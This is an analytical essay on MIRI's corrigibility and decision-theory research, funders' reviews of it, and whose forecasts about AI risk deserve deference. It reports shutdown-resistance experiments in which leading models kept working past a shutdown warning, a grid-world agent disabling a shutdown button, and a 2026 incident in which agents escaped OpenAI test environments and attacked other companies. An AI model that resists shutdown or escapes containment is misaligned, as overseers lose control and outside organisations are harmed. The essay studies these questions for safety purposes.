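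In Hudson's example, an agent in a simple grid world has to cross a tile that may trigger a request to shut down. An ordinary agent ignores the request. If its designers have forbidden it to refuse, it makes a detour to a button that disables such requests. Hudson's agent goes straight across and shuts down if asked.

Hudson reports that the method meets four of the five 2015 conditions without loss of performance, and that an extension deals with the condition about new agents. The method does not penalise an agent for blocking corrections when it loses nothing by doing so. Developers would also have to get a trained system to adopt the new goal and keep it, which Soares considers the central difficulty of alignment. But if the method works as described, MIRI missed a formula close to the one it wanted.

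*The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes a stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem, though it cites the 2015 paper for this. It also describes Christiano's different approach to corrigibility, which needs no formula. If training rewards a system for deferring to people and penalises it for avoiding shutdown, the system may develop a stable disposition to accept correction, and small errors in that disposition may correct themselves. Nobody has yet shown whether this would happen in a very capable system. If it would, corrigibility could still work even if someone proved that no formula exists.

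Besides the failed search, Yudkowsky's pessimism about corrigibility rests on a general argument that almost any goal gives an agent some reason to stay switched on, since it can do little once it is off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that these can outweigh its reason to stay on. A catastrophe would also set back many of its goals. The general argument therefore needs further assumptions about what the agent wants to show that a dangerous system would resist shutdown. Thorstad and Yudkowsky can argue about those assumptions without settling how good MIRI's researchers were.

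### MIRI's other results

MIRI's best-known mathematical result concerns how to be uncertain about logic and arithmetic. Ordinary probability theory is awkward here because it assumes a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs. A real reasoner doesn't know the trillionth digit of pi, even though the definition of pi determines it.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the solution as a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 50 cents means the reasoner gives the statement a 50 per cent chance of being true. The reasoner counts as a logical inductor if, roughly, no efficient trading strategy that risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits from its prices over time.

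*Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm that provably meets this standard. Any reasoner that meets it learns to predict patterns among true and false statements, often long before it has the resources to check them. When a series of statements seems randomly true or false, the reasoner learns to use suitable averages. It also learns accurate beliefs about its own beliefs while avoiding paradoxes of self-reference. But the standard rules out only unlimited profits over time, so the reasoner may make serious mistakes before it learns.

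MIRI's work on decision theory is about how to choose when other agents can predict or copy the chooser. For example, suppose two identical programs in separate rooms can each keep one dollar or send three dollars to the other. Whatever the other does, each program is a dollar better off keeping its dollar, so on the usual reasoning both keep it and get one dollar each. In functional decision theory, an agent compares what would happen if its decision procedure gave each possible answer. Both programs use the same procedure and will make the same choice, so both send the money and get three dollars each.

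Embedded agency is a broader set of questions about reasoners that are part of the world they reason about. A Go program can treat the board as separate from itself, but a physical AI is smaller than its surroundings and may have to reason about changes to its own hardware or software. Its parts may also work against each other. MIRI's researchers wanted a theory that applied to such a system.

The idea of a learned optimiser connects more directly with present methods. Developers may train a system to score well and get one that searches and plans for itself, but for a different goal. In 2018 MIRI announced a forthcoming paper on this, "The Inner Alignment Problem", by Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others. MIRI later recommended the published version, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, as an introduction to its research area. Hubinger's recent worry about training AI on long real-world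 tasks is partly about this kind of system.

Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, called the aim of MIRI's research "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which mathematicians in 1700 talked about confusedly but a modern student can learn to reason about correctly. Soares thought logical induction had made MIRI a little less confused about how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts. MIRI did not expect developers to put most of its theories directly into a product.

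This is a reasonable aim for a young science, but it makes progress difficult to measure. Soares admitted that outsiders would have to recognise most of the progress from abstract arguments, with few practical demonstrations. Yudkowsky says the rest of the field judges its own work badly, but MIRI was asking outsiders to judge its work in much the same way.

### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to assess the quality of MIRI's research. MIRI chose five of its best results from the previous 18 months, giving some preference to work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. Four dealt with uncertainty about logic and one with how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself. The reviewers included seven computer science professors, a graduate student and four technical advisers, among them Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic.

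The reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its reviewer thought only a limited number of computer scientists could have written. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and thought such a student would have been substantially more productive with supervision. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

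Christiano took part in the review, so he is not an independent second source. But he was not hostile to MIRI, and he tended to be the most optimistic of the four advisers about its work. The funder thought this might be because he understood the alignment problem better.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It had strong reservations about the research but wanted to recognise MIRI's early work explaining the alignment problem. It was also unsure of its verdict because few people were clearly qualified to judge such unusual research.

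MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, the reviewers would probably not be impressed without more discussion than they had time for. If that was right, the poor reviews are weak evidence against MIRI. But then nobody outside MIRI could use them to tell whether its research programme was successful.

The review is also a poor guide to MIRI's chances of finding a formula for corrigibility. None of the five results was about the off switch, and the selection favoured newer staff over people such as Yudkowsky and Soares. The review gives some support to Christiano's low opinion of MIRI, but it cannot establish a figure of 10 per cent.

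Logical induction did not get an outside review in 2016 because MIRI had not yet written it up. The following year, a machine-learning researcher generally regarded in the field as outstanding reviewed it very positively. This review was a major reason for the next grant. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) puts that grant at $3.75 million over three years. The funder's advisers remained sceptical on balance, but the funder now saw a stronger case that MIRI's research had some chance of being extremely valuable. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) reports another $2.65 million for the next two years.

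These larger grants were bets on a possibility, so they do not show that the funder had changed its mind about MIRI's research as a whole. But one able reviewer thought much more highly of the work than most earlier reviewers had. Yudkowsky could fairly cite this as evidence that the field has trouble recognising good research, even when the judges are well qualified and careful.

### Daniel Dewey's estimate

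Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda for the 2016 review. In 2017 he gave his own estimates of its usefulness. He thought there was about a 20 per cent chance that MIRI's theory of reliable agents would significantly help people build aligned systems if the theory became highly developed and other alignment work made little progress. He lowered the figure to about 10 per cent to allow for other research that might make the theory unnecessary.

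Dewey mainly doubted that the theory would apply to real systems. He knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone fix or design a practical AI, though the best existing descriptions had been around for years. He was about 75 per cent confident that training systems on human examples and feedback was more promising.

The research also had fewer strong supporters among AI researchers than he would have expected if it were very promising. But he gave MIRI's decision theory as a counterexample. A few philosophers who had studied it seriously had convinced him that it was a very significant step forward, yet it had surprisingly little support in their profession, which he blamed partly on social dynamics and poor communication. He thought this explanation was less likely to apply to the rest of MIRI's research, because the reviewers had generally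 described the papers accurately and praised some of them.

Soares replied that Dewey was looking for the wrong kind of usefulness. MIRI hoped its theories would help in the way that probability theory helps machine-learning researchers, who use it to choose methods and understand why they work. He also gave an example of how a small, early design choice can cause lasting trouble. In the 1970s, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this was still causing security faults decades later.

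Dewey has the better case on whether the theory would apply soon. Today's leading AI systems are built with deep learning and get much of their knowledge from human writing. The advisers expected MIRI's work to help least in a future close to this one. Soares could still be right that developers will regret building such systems without a better theory.

Even Dewey was glad to support some of this work at about its existing scale. He thought that few others were likely to do it, and that there was more than a 1 per cent chance that MIRI's views were closer to the truth than his own.

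### The research that MIRI kept private

In 2017 MIRI began a programme that differed from its work on ideal reasoners. Its staff tried to build new foundations for AI, as an alternative to training by gradient descent, so that people could understand how the systems worked from the start. In *2018 Update*, Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

Soares also announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless it decided there was a good reason to release them. Its researchers worried that a deeper understanding of intelligence might help others build more powerful AI. Some had found themselves avoiding whole areas of thought because they did not know where an idea might lead, and they reported thinking more freely when they knew they would not have to publish. He also thought that explaining half-formed ideas to people unlikely to use them was a waste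 of time.

Soares listed the drawbacks himself and expected them to be substantial. MIRI would get less criticism from other scientists and find it harder to assess possible recruits, and donors would have trouble telling whether its work deserved support.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the programme had largely failed. Soares did not know whether MIRI had done the work badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI gave up partly because progress seemed too slow to produce anything before AGI arrived. Some staff still hoped to rescue parts of the work.

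Soares's uncertainty supports Christiano's argument. If the programme's leader cannot tell whether the difficulty lay in the problem or in the attempt, nobody should treat the programme's failure as strong evidence about the problem. Outsiders are in a worse position to judge because they cannot examine most of what MIRI tried. In the same update, though, MIRI said that disappointment with its own methods had not made it less pessimistic about other people's.

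In 2023 MIRI put policy and communication first, though it continued some of its older theoretical research. MIRI (2024) explained that it had lost hope of a technical solution in time, and that politicians and the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. One staff member, who dissented in the announcement, thought research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and wanted more experimental work, including work that could help governments set safety standards. By the end of the year, MIRI was hiring for communications and technical governance (MIRI, 2024).

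### Whether a critic needs a solution

One defence of Yudkowsky is that he can find faults in other people's plans without having a plan of his own. Someone who has never proved a theorem can still notice that a colleague's proof of it divides by zero. Whether Soares is right that ELK would stop working when a system's abilities increase suddenly does not depend on whether MIRI has ever produced a useful result.

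The defence is sound for criticisms like that, which other people can check. It does not help Yudkowsky when he uses MIRI's failures as evidence of how hard alignment is. The person who notices the division by zero has not shown that the theorem is false, and their own failed attempts to prove it are evidence of its difficulty only if they are good at proving theorems.

### Harshness towards its own work

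MIRI included its own work when it said that the field had made little progress. In 2022 Soares expected the theoretical directions MIRI supported to need a century at their recent pace. He said, though, that early breakthroughs might speed up later ones, or that one of fifty researchers might succeed where three to six had not.

This makes the charge look less self-serving, but not more accurate. MIRI may have judged everyone's work honestly, including its own, and still used the wrong standard. MIRI also criticized its progress more harshly than its choice of problems. Soares thought only a few approaches addressed the central difficulty, and they included the work of Garrabrant and Kosoy, whom MIRI supported.

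The century estimate is also awkward for Yudkowsky, because a research programme that needs a century can't reveal much about the problem in its first ten years. MIRI could have been on the right path and still have had nothing decisive to show by 2022.

### The value of setting a problem

The best defence of MIRI's record is that MIRI described important problems before most other people were interested in them. Open Philanthropy found that MIRI was writing publicly and in depth about the alignment problem as early as 2001. Dewey noted that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had since made that problem a central theme of his work, and that researchers at Russell's centre were publishing on corrigibility. Dewey thought these topics had attracted much more interest than MIRI's theory of ideal agents.

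The 2015 paper ended without a solution, but later researchers have continued to build on it. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, treated its off-switch problem as an engineering problem to which philosophers and decision theorists could contribute. He later proposed agents that compare possible futures only when those futures are equally long, so that they will not give up anything to stay switched on. Hudson objects that this design can reduce performance and does not guarantee corrigibility, but he uses MIRI's five conditions to judge his own method.

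Researchers have also begun to measure shutdown resistance in real systems. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, found ways to continue in 88 to 95 per cent of cases. An instruction to allow the shutdown lowered the rate to 2 per cent or less for the OpenAI models, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then tested three leading models and found that the resistance disappeared when they told the models exactly how to comply.

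These results show that the question was worth asking, since MIRI's researchers had described a failure that developers could later look for in their own products. They do not show that MIRI's mathematics was right about such models, which may simply have been trying to finish the task they were given.

A well-chosen problem can also mislead researchers if it is framed wrongly. Thorstad argues that concern about shutdown has produced technical solutions that make AI systems perform worse, although nobody has shown that dangerous systems would be so hard to switch off. Researchers will have to weigh the loss in performance against the evidence. Still, MIRI deserves credit for giving them a problem definite enough to argue about, even if Hudson or someone else solves it.

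### What the counter-charge changes

Christiano's argument weakens one reason for believing that alignment is extremely hard, but it does not refute the charge. Soares's argument that abilities generalise further than goals doesn't depend on how well MIRI did its research, and neither does the complaint that most researchers avoid the central problem. Christiano accepts much of that complaint, and several of the people Soares criticised agreed that they were working on something else.

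MIRI's history gives a little support to the charge that the field cannot recognise progress. A careful funder spent months on five results and still doubted its verdict, and then one new review helped persuade it to make a much larger grant. Either MIRI's work was valuable and most of the reviewers missed it, or it was not and Yudkowsky and Soares spent years on it before they could tell.

MIRI's record weakens Yudkowsky's charge most on the question of ability. He judged other researchers largely by whether they could notice lethal difficulties without help. MIRI was good at noticing them but did not find solutions, so this ability is evidently not enough by itself. Some researchers who would fail his test may be better than he is at solving a problem once someone has described it.

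A funder who accepts Christiano's argument should therefore treat Yudkowsky's claims differently depending on his reasons. If he points to a specific flaw in a plan, the funder can ask other people to check for it. But the funder should not rely on his claim that a whole approach is hopeless because MIRI tried it without first asking how MIRI tried it and whether a stronger team has tried it.

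## Whose judgement has earned deference

A funder can ask specialists to check whether a plan has a particular flaw, but most people cannot tell who is right when the specialists disagree. Someone who has never trained a neural network is unlikely to work out alone whether ARC's reporter would keep up with a system whose abilities had suddenly grown. They will probably fall back on epistemic deference, which means moving their belief towards another person's because of who that person is.

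People who defer to someone else's judgement on AI risk can end up with very different estimates depending on whom they choose. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 as though extinction were almost certain. Garfinkel, whose essay on deferring to Yudkowsky appeared that June, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a few per cent.

Garfinkel wrote most of his essay after reading "Death with Dignity", which had a big effect on its readers although it contained hardly any new arguments. He inferred that many of them were reacting simply to Yudkowsky's belief in its conclusion. If that belief was wrong, they might neglect other dangers, suffer needless anxiety and put off possible recruits. Garfinkel did not accuse Yudkowsky of demanding deference, since Yudkowsky had explained his reasoning at great length and often warned people against relying on him too much.

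### Nanotechnology and AGI by 2010

In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, to arrive suddenly and no later than 2010. He thought people were virtually certain to misuse it and that it could destroy the planet, so he wanted superintelligence to come first. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI. By 2022, twelve years after the latest date he had predicted, nobody had built anything of the kind.

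Yudkowsky also expected his own small team to build the superintelligence. In 2001 he predicted that its AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute began work on a programming language called Flare and promised in its documentation that Flare would contain ideas no other language had. Around 2005 he still thought a handful of brilliant programmers could build AGI from a theory he was developing. Garfinkel saw little sign that any of this had helped later AI research, though he admitted he had only skimmed, or not properly read, some of it.

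Garfinkel's next example comes from a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky, who liked the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement", imagined a small team combining a few deep insights of its own with published research to write an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. The AI would then improve explosively. Hanson asked about economic output growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded right only for the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected that it would take some years to push the AI to a critical point, and that the AI would then improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold before it had nanotechnology, and more afterwards.

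Yudkowsky thought a small team might be enough because a person's genetic information fits into less than a gigabyte and a fairly small change in brain design seems to separate humans from chimpanzees. Garfinkel answered that a short program might still need an enormous amount of computing power, which is roughly how things turned out. The companies that build leading models spend heavily on data and computing, both of which Hanson had said Yudkowsky was underrating.

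A commenter under the essay thought Yudkowsky's side of the debate had aged much better than Hanson's. The design of a modern model fits in a few dozen lines of code, and one large general model now does work that Hanson had expected many specialised ones to do. The commenter even counted the huge growth in computing power in Yudkowsky's favour, which is hard to reconcile with his picture of an AI built in a basement. But Yudkowsky does seem to have been right that the basic design could be simple and general. Hanson was also badly wrong to praise Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by entering facts by hand.

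Garfinkel also included two examples that are more disputable. In the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the risk of catastrophe at around 50 per cent, using arguments that depended heavily on a very sudden takeoff. A few years later he emphasised "coherence arguments", which start from the idea that an agent with inconsistent preferences can be led to make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. They are supposed to show that a very capable AI will behave as though it were maximising a single score. Garfinkel agreed with Shah and others that these arguments are little help in predicting how real systems will behave. Both examples count against Yudkowsky only for someone who already thinks his arguments were weak, so they can't help a reader who is unable to judge those arguments.

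### What Garfinkel took back

Garfinkel later wrote about what his essay had got wrong. He had argued that Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no special weight, but Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk longer than anyone else and had developed many of the original arguments. Garfinkel still believed that Yudkowsky's bad forecasts at least cancelled out these advantages, but admitted that he had hardly argued for this.

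He also regretted not explaining where the examples came from. Some years earlier he had read old papers and mailing lists to learn the history of the subject. He came away thinking that a dramatic, overconfident belief about technology had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He kept meeting people who thought Yudkowsky's record was exceptionally good, so he wrote down the first counterexamples that came to mind. The essay had described them as cherry-picked. The examples show that Yudkowsky can be confidently wrong about technology, but not how often he is wrong.

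Garfinkel wished he had claimed only that nobody in the 2000s had good enough arguments to be very confident of a sudden takeoff. He thought he might drop the example about coherence arguments, because commenters had pointed out a more favourable reading of Yudkowsky.

Garfinkel did not withdraw the nanotechnology example, which one critic had compared to holding a silly school essay against somebody. He replied that very few people of that age decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade, found an organisation to deal with it and devote years of their lives to the work. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast also closely resembles the one he makes about AI now.

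Garfinkel also argued more generally that the first person to take a theory seriously, such as the theory that Covid leaked from a laboratory, is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. That person may be attached to the theory, or may have been early because they were more confident than the evidence justified. People who dismissed the theory at first and later took it seriously have at least shown that they can change their minds.

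### Which ideas to examine and how likely they are

Richard Ngo, who had debated Yudkowsky the previous winter, strongly objected to the essay. He called Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic. He thought most people with cleaner records owed them to never having made a big claim, often because they had not come up with the important ideas themselves. He wrote that for anyone breaking new ground, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". The effective altruism community, which includes many of the people who fund and work on AI safety, had moved strongly in Yudkowsky's direction over the previous decade, and Ngo thought this was much better evidence.

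Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought readers should still give his views a good deal of weight after correcting for this. He also worried about rewarding caution. People who adjust their opinions towards everyone else's will usually look more accurate than people who state what they personally think, but if everyone defers to the more cautious group, they end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring.

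Garfinkel did not dispute that Yudkowsky is unusually innovative, but replied that this is a separate question from whether Yudkowsky's probabilities deserve unusual weight. He argued that the community had already decided to take AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5 per cent or 99 per cent.

Garfinkel is right about the distinction. Yudkowsky's early work on alignment is a good reason to hear out his next warning, even if it sounds strange, and to pay somebody to look into it. It is a much weaker reason to accept his estimate of how likely the danger is. In several forecasts he identified real possibilities but thought they were much nearer or more certain than they were. Reading him for ideas and looking elsewhere for probabilities would have worked well in those cases.

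Ngo thought this overlooked the fact that a person's ideas and probabilities belong to one picture of the world. If you take the probability from one expert and an estimate of what work is useful from another, you may end up with a plan that neither would recommend.

### What difference the weight makes

Ngo argued that a twofold difference in somebody's confidence would seldom change a funder's decision. In his example, the value of a proposed organisation depends on whether Yudkowsky's main claims are right, which Yudkowsky thinks is 90 per cent likely and Ngo thinks is 10 per cent likely. A funder who halves Yudkowsky's figure to 45 per cent, gives it 30 per cent of the weight and gives Ngo's figure the rest ends up with 20.5 per cent. That is only about twice the estimate of a funder who ignores Yudkowsky, and other uncertainties about a grant are usually larger.

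Rohin Shah thought the differences were often far larger. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at about 99.99 per cent. On that estimate, work to prevent a pandemic from ending civilisation would matter in only one future out of 10,000, because AI would kill everyone in the others. Shah put the risk from AI below 50 per cent, so on his estimate the same work would matter in more than half of all futures.

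In his other example, Shah guessed that Yudkowsky would give a typical set of alignment papers less than a 1 per cent chance of helping a newcomer become an effective researcher, while Shah himself would give them more than 50 per cent. Someone choosing a reading list for students would have to side with one of them or find a third opinion.

The two men came closer to agreeing when Shah suggested another way to understand Ngo's proposal. A funder could choose several advisers, give each a weight, and spend a matching share of the money as each one recommends. Ngo gave Yudkowsky's worldview a weight of about 15 or 20 per cent. Shah accepted that the method was sensible but pointed out that the weights would still matter a lot. Reducing an adviser's weight from 50 to 30 per cent moves a fifth of the budget.

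Ngo added that the weights should reflect how well each person's past advice would have worked, with forecasts only a rough guide to that. Shah thought this would be fairer in principle but extremely hard to do. Yudkowsky's history shows the difficulty. A funder who started following his advice in 2000, when he was still trying to hasten superhuman AI, would judge him very differently from one who started in 2005, after he had turned to alignment.

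### The predictions Christiano wanted to see

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano took Yudkowsky to be claiming that the last twenty years had largely confirmed his way of thinking. Christiano replied that, if so, Yudkowsky should be able to make better predictions than people who think differently. Christiano offered to forecast any questions Yudkowsky considered a fair test, or to suggest some himself, and expected to do slightly better. He argued that if nobody could find a subject on which Yudkowsky's intuitions gave better forecasts, readers should doubt that Yudkowsky had learned much from those twenty years.

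Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's record was impossible to assess. In his view, Yudkowsky tends to notice something that will matter in the long run and then assert, without much argument, that it will matter soon. The prediction is always due a little later, so the evidence never quite contradicts it. Christiano thought this had led Yudkowsky to greatly overrate his record, and that Yudkowsky would have lost many bets over the previous ten years if he had made concrete ones.

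Christiano did know of two predictions Yudkowsky had made about how science works. Yudkowsky had bet that physicists were wrong to believe in the Higgs boson, a particle that their theories required, and researchers at the CERN laboratory announced its discovery in 2012. He had also often said that real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry.

The forecast about a small group is the more damaging of the two, because Yudkowsky repeated it often and it was about his own subject. The Higgs bet is hard to weigh because Christiano does not give the odds. Someone who bets against the experts at long odds expects to lose most of the time but can still profit overall. But if Yudkowsky accepted even odds, he was badly overconfident about a field outside his expertise.

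### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky had already agreed on one good test. In November 2021 they discussed whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which the world's best school mathematicians have nine hours over two days to solve six problems. Yudkowsky put the chance that the ability would exist at 16 per cent or more, whether or not its developer published the model. Christiano settled on 8 per cent for a gold by an AI built before the contest, and 4 per cent for an AI solving the hardest problem.

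In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had reached the gold-medal standard. Each had solved five of that year's six problems within the time allowed, missing only the sixth and hardest, and scored 35 points out of 42.

Yudkowsky therefore did better, but only by a factor of two, because he had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had. A reader who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. A reader who had trusted Christiano three times as much should still favour Christiano, by 3 to 2. Christiano had written in advance that a gold would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, which is the same factor of two.

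| Result by 2025 | Yudkowsky | Christiano | How far it should move a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI reaches gold | 16% | 8% | 2 to 1 towards Yudkowsky |
| No AI reaches gold | 84% | 92% | 1.1 to 1 towards Christiano |

Yudkowsky said "at least" 16 per cent, so he may privately have thought a gold was more likely than that. If he had stated 32 per cent, his advantage would have been 4 to 1. But readers can't credit him with a number he did not state, and even at 16 per cent he thought a gold would probably not happen. One bet of this size settles very little. If Yudkowsky won ten unrelated bets like this one, his advantage would be about 1,000 to 1, so Christiano was right to want a long series of predictions.

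The two men had also argued that winter about whether AI would improve steadily or in leaps. A reader who later reviewed part of that exchange thought Christiano looked mildly better, because Christiano had expected large investment and revenue before AGI and a fairly smooth improvement in programming ability, and both seemed to be happening. The reader found it hard to be sure because Yudkowsky had mostly avoided confident predictions.

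The Olympiad result is even weaker evidence about who can judge alignment research. Markers could compare the systems' answers with known solutions, but no one can yet check whether a training method will keep a superintelligence aligned. Someone could correctly predict how quickly AI will learn mathematics without knowing whether interpretability or debate will work. The result is indirectly relevant, because researchers have less time to learn from weak systems if abilities arrive sooner than they expect. But two large companies reached gold within days of each other, which also doesn't fit Yudkowsky's picture of a single team in a basement.

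### How other forecasters have done

Most people whom a cautious reader might have trusted instead underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, also scored his own forecasts. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

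The table gives some of the results. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
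| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Solution announced in September 2026 |

The researchers in the last row answered in December 2024. Less than two years later, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, and Todd adds that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027.

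People who expected very rapid progress came closer. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over programming and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. They found that progress on what they could measure had run at about 65 per cent of the speed they predicted, and in July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75 per cent. At the slower speed, the final stage would come between late 2027 and the middle of 2029. They had somewhat overestimated the speed of progress, but most of the others had underestimated it by much more. Todd calls their forecast one of the most accurate.

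This partly supports Ngo's warning about preferring people who sound moderate. Anyone who dismissed predictions of fast progress because they sounded extreme would have been badly wrong about the last two years.

But the leaders of AI companies also did well. Todd found that they were only a little too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months usually happened in six to eighteen. Few people who worry about AI would take that record as a reason to believe the same leaders when they say their products are safe. Likewise, even if Yudkowsky had a good record of predicting what AI will be able to do, it would not show that he could tell which alignment research is worthless.

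### Forecasts about alignment

To answer that, someone would have to grade forecasts about alignment itself. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that forecasters were rigorously grading their claims about test scores and revenue, while their claims about alignment stayed essentially unfalsifiable. The commenter wrote that until something goes badly wrong, nobody can grade a prediction that a model is aligned.

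That is true only of the biggest claims. When Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several ways to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving, some worked far better than others. Yudkowsky, Christiano and the company's own researchers could all have written down their guesses beforehand. A few dozen such forecasts would give outsiders better evidence of who understands alignment training than any forecast about the Higgs boson.

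Each side can point to developments that fit its expectations. Christiano expected researchers to be able to study deception before it became fatal, and they are studying it. Yudkowsky expected models to learn to look more aligned than they were, and developers now have to allow for models that suspect they are being tested. Neither man said how common these things would be by 2026, so it's impossible to tell who was closer.

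Optimists at the AI labs have not earned much trust either. OpenAI gave its superalignment team until July 2027 to solve the main technical problems, but closed the team after ten months. The deadline was a goal more than a forecast, but OpenAI must have thought it had some chance of meeting it.

Some people inside OpenAI judged a nearer danger better. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays a New York Times report that two employees emailed top executives, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Months later, models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face.

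These two employees correctly warned about a specific weakness, which cannot be said of most of the famous participants in this dispute. But after the attack, journalists had reason to look for ignored warnings, not for warnings that came to nothing. The example is cherry-picked, as Garfinkel's were, and it does not show that OpenAI's staff are good forecasters in general. The employees' disagreement with OpenAI's executives about whether the tests were safe enough does show that "the laboratories" have no single judgement to defer to.

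### A year after the book

In September 2026, Yudkowsky and colleagues looked back on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in an anniversary post, *One Year Closer*. Their recap of the year prominently features the same incident. By their account, AI agents got loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and began hacking other companies in July. OpenAI did not disclose this until the end of July, and outsiders learned only in August that it was much worse than the first announcements had implied.

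The episode is bad news about how well companies control their models, and it fits the book's general outlook. It gives much less support to the book's main claim, that anyone who builds superhuman AI will cause human extinction. Someone can expect agents to break rules and escape weak restraints without expecting them to kill everyone. Christiano had written in 2022 that AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. The episode fits both his view and Yudkowsky's, so it is weak evidence about which of them has better judgement.

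Yudkowsky and colleagues also repeat a description by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in which a series of secret AI "civilizations" rose and fell inside OpenAI over the summer. In their retelling, the agents chose leaders, investigated their own mortality and sacrificed themselves for one another. Marcus (2026) objected to Patel's version in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Anil Seth, who studies consciousness, also objected. He agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that companies needed much better ways to contain them, but he thought Patel's wording was dangerously misleading.

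A reader who can't inspect the records has to defer to somebody's description of them. "The agents coordinated to get internet access" and "a civilisation rose up" may describe the same events, but the second makes the book's story seem much closer to coming true. Yudkowsky and Soares chose the more dramatic description, the habit Garfinkel had complained about.

The book's argument has also changed little over the years. Asterisk's review, *More Was Possible*, describes roughly the first two thirds of it as the story that Yudkowsky and others were telling online between 2005 and 2008. An argument can stay the same because it was right from the start, but in 2008 Yudkowsky expected something quite different from the AI that emerged, which depends on huge companies, huge amounts of computing power and human writing. If none of this changed his conclusion, either the conclusion never depended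 on how people would build AI, or he has not given enough weight to what he got wrong. His supporters can fairly choose the first explanation, but then the success of deep learning is no evidence for his view.

Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares puts the odds that humanity has less than ten years left at better than even. He has stopped saving for retirement, so he evidently means it, but his sincerity doesn't make the forecast accurate. The forecast can never gain him credibility, because nobody would be left to credit him if it came true. If humanity is still here in 2036, he will lose some credibility.

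Christiano, whom many readers trusted as the calmer alternative to Yudkowsky, has become more alarmed. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. He is still far from Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

Ngo had argued that people with very different probabilities often recommend the same thing, and this has largely happened with slowing down AI. Christiano and Yudkowsky would now give a politician similar advice on whether to support a pause, though they would disagree about how long it should last. A donor deciding whether to fund more alignment research still has to choose between them, because Yudkowsky thinks the money would produce mostly noise, while Christiano thinks researchers can learn a lot from experiments before any critical try.
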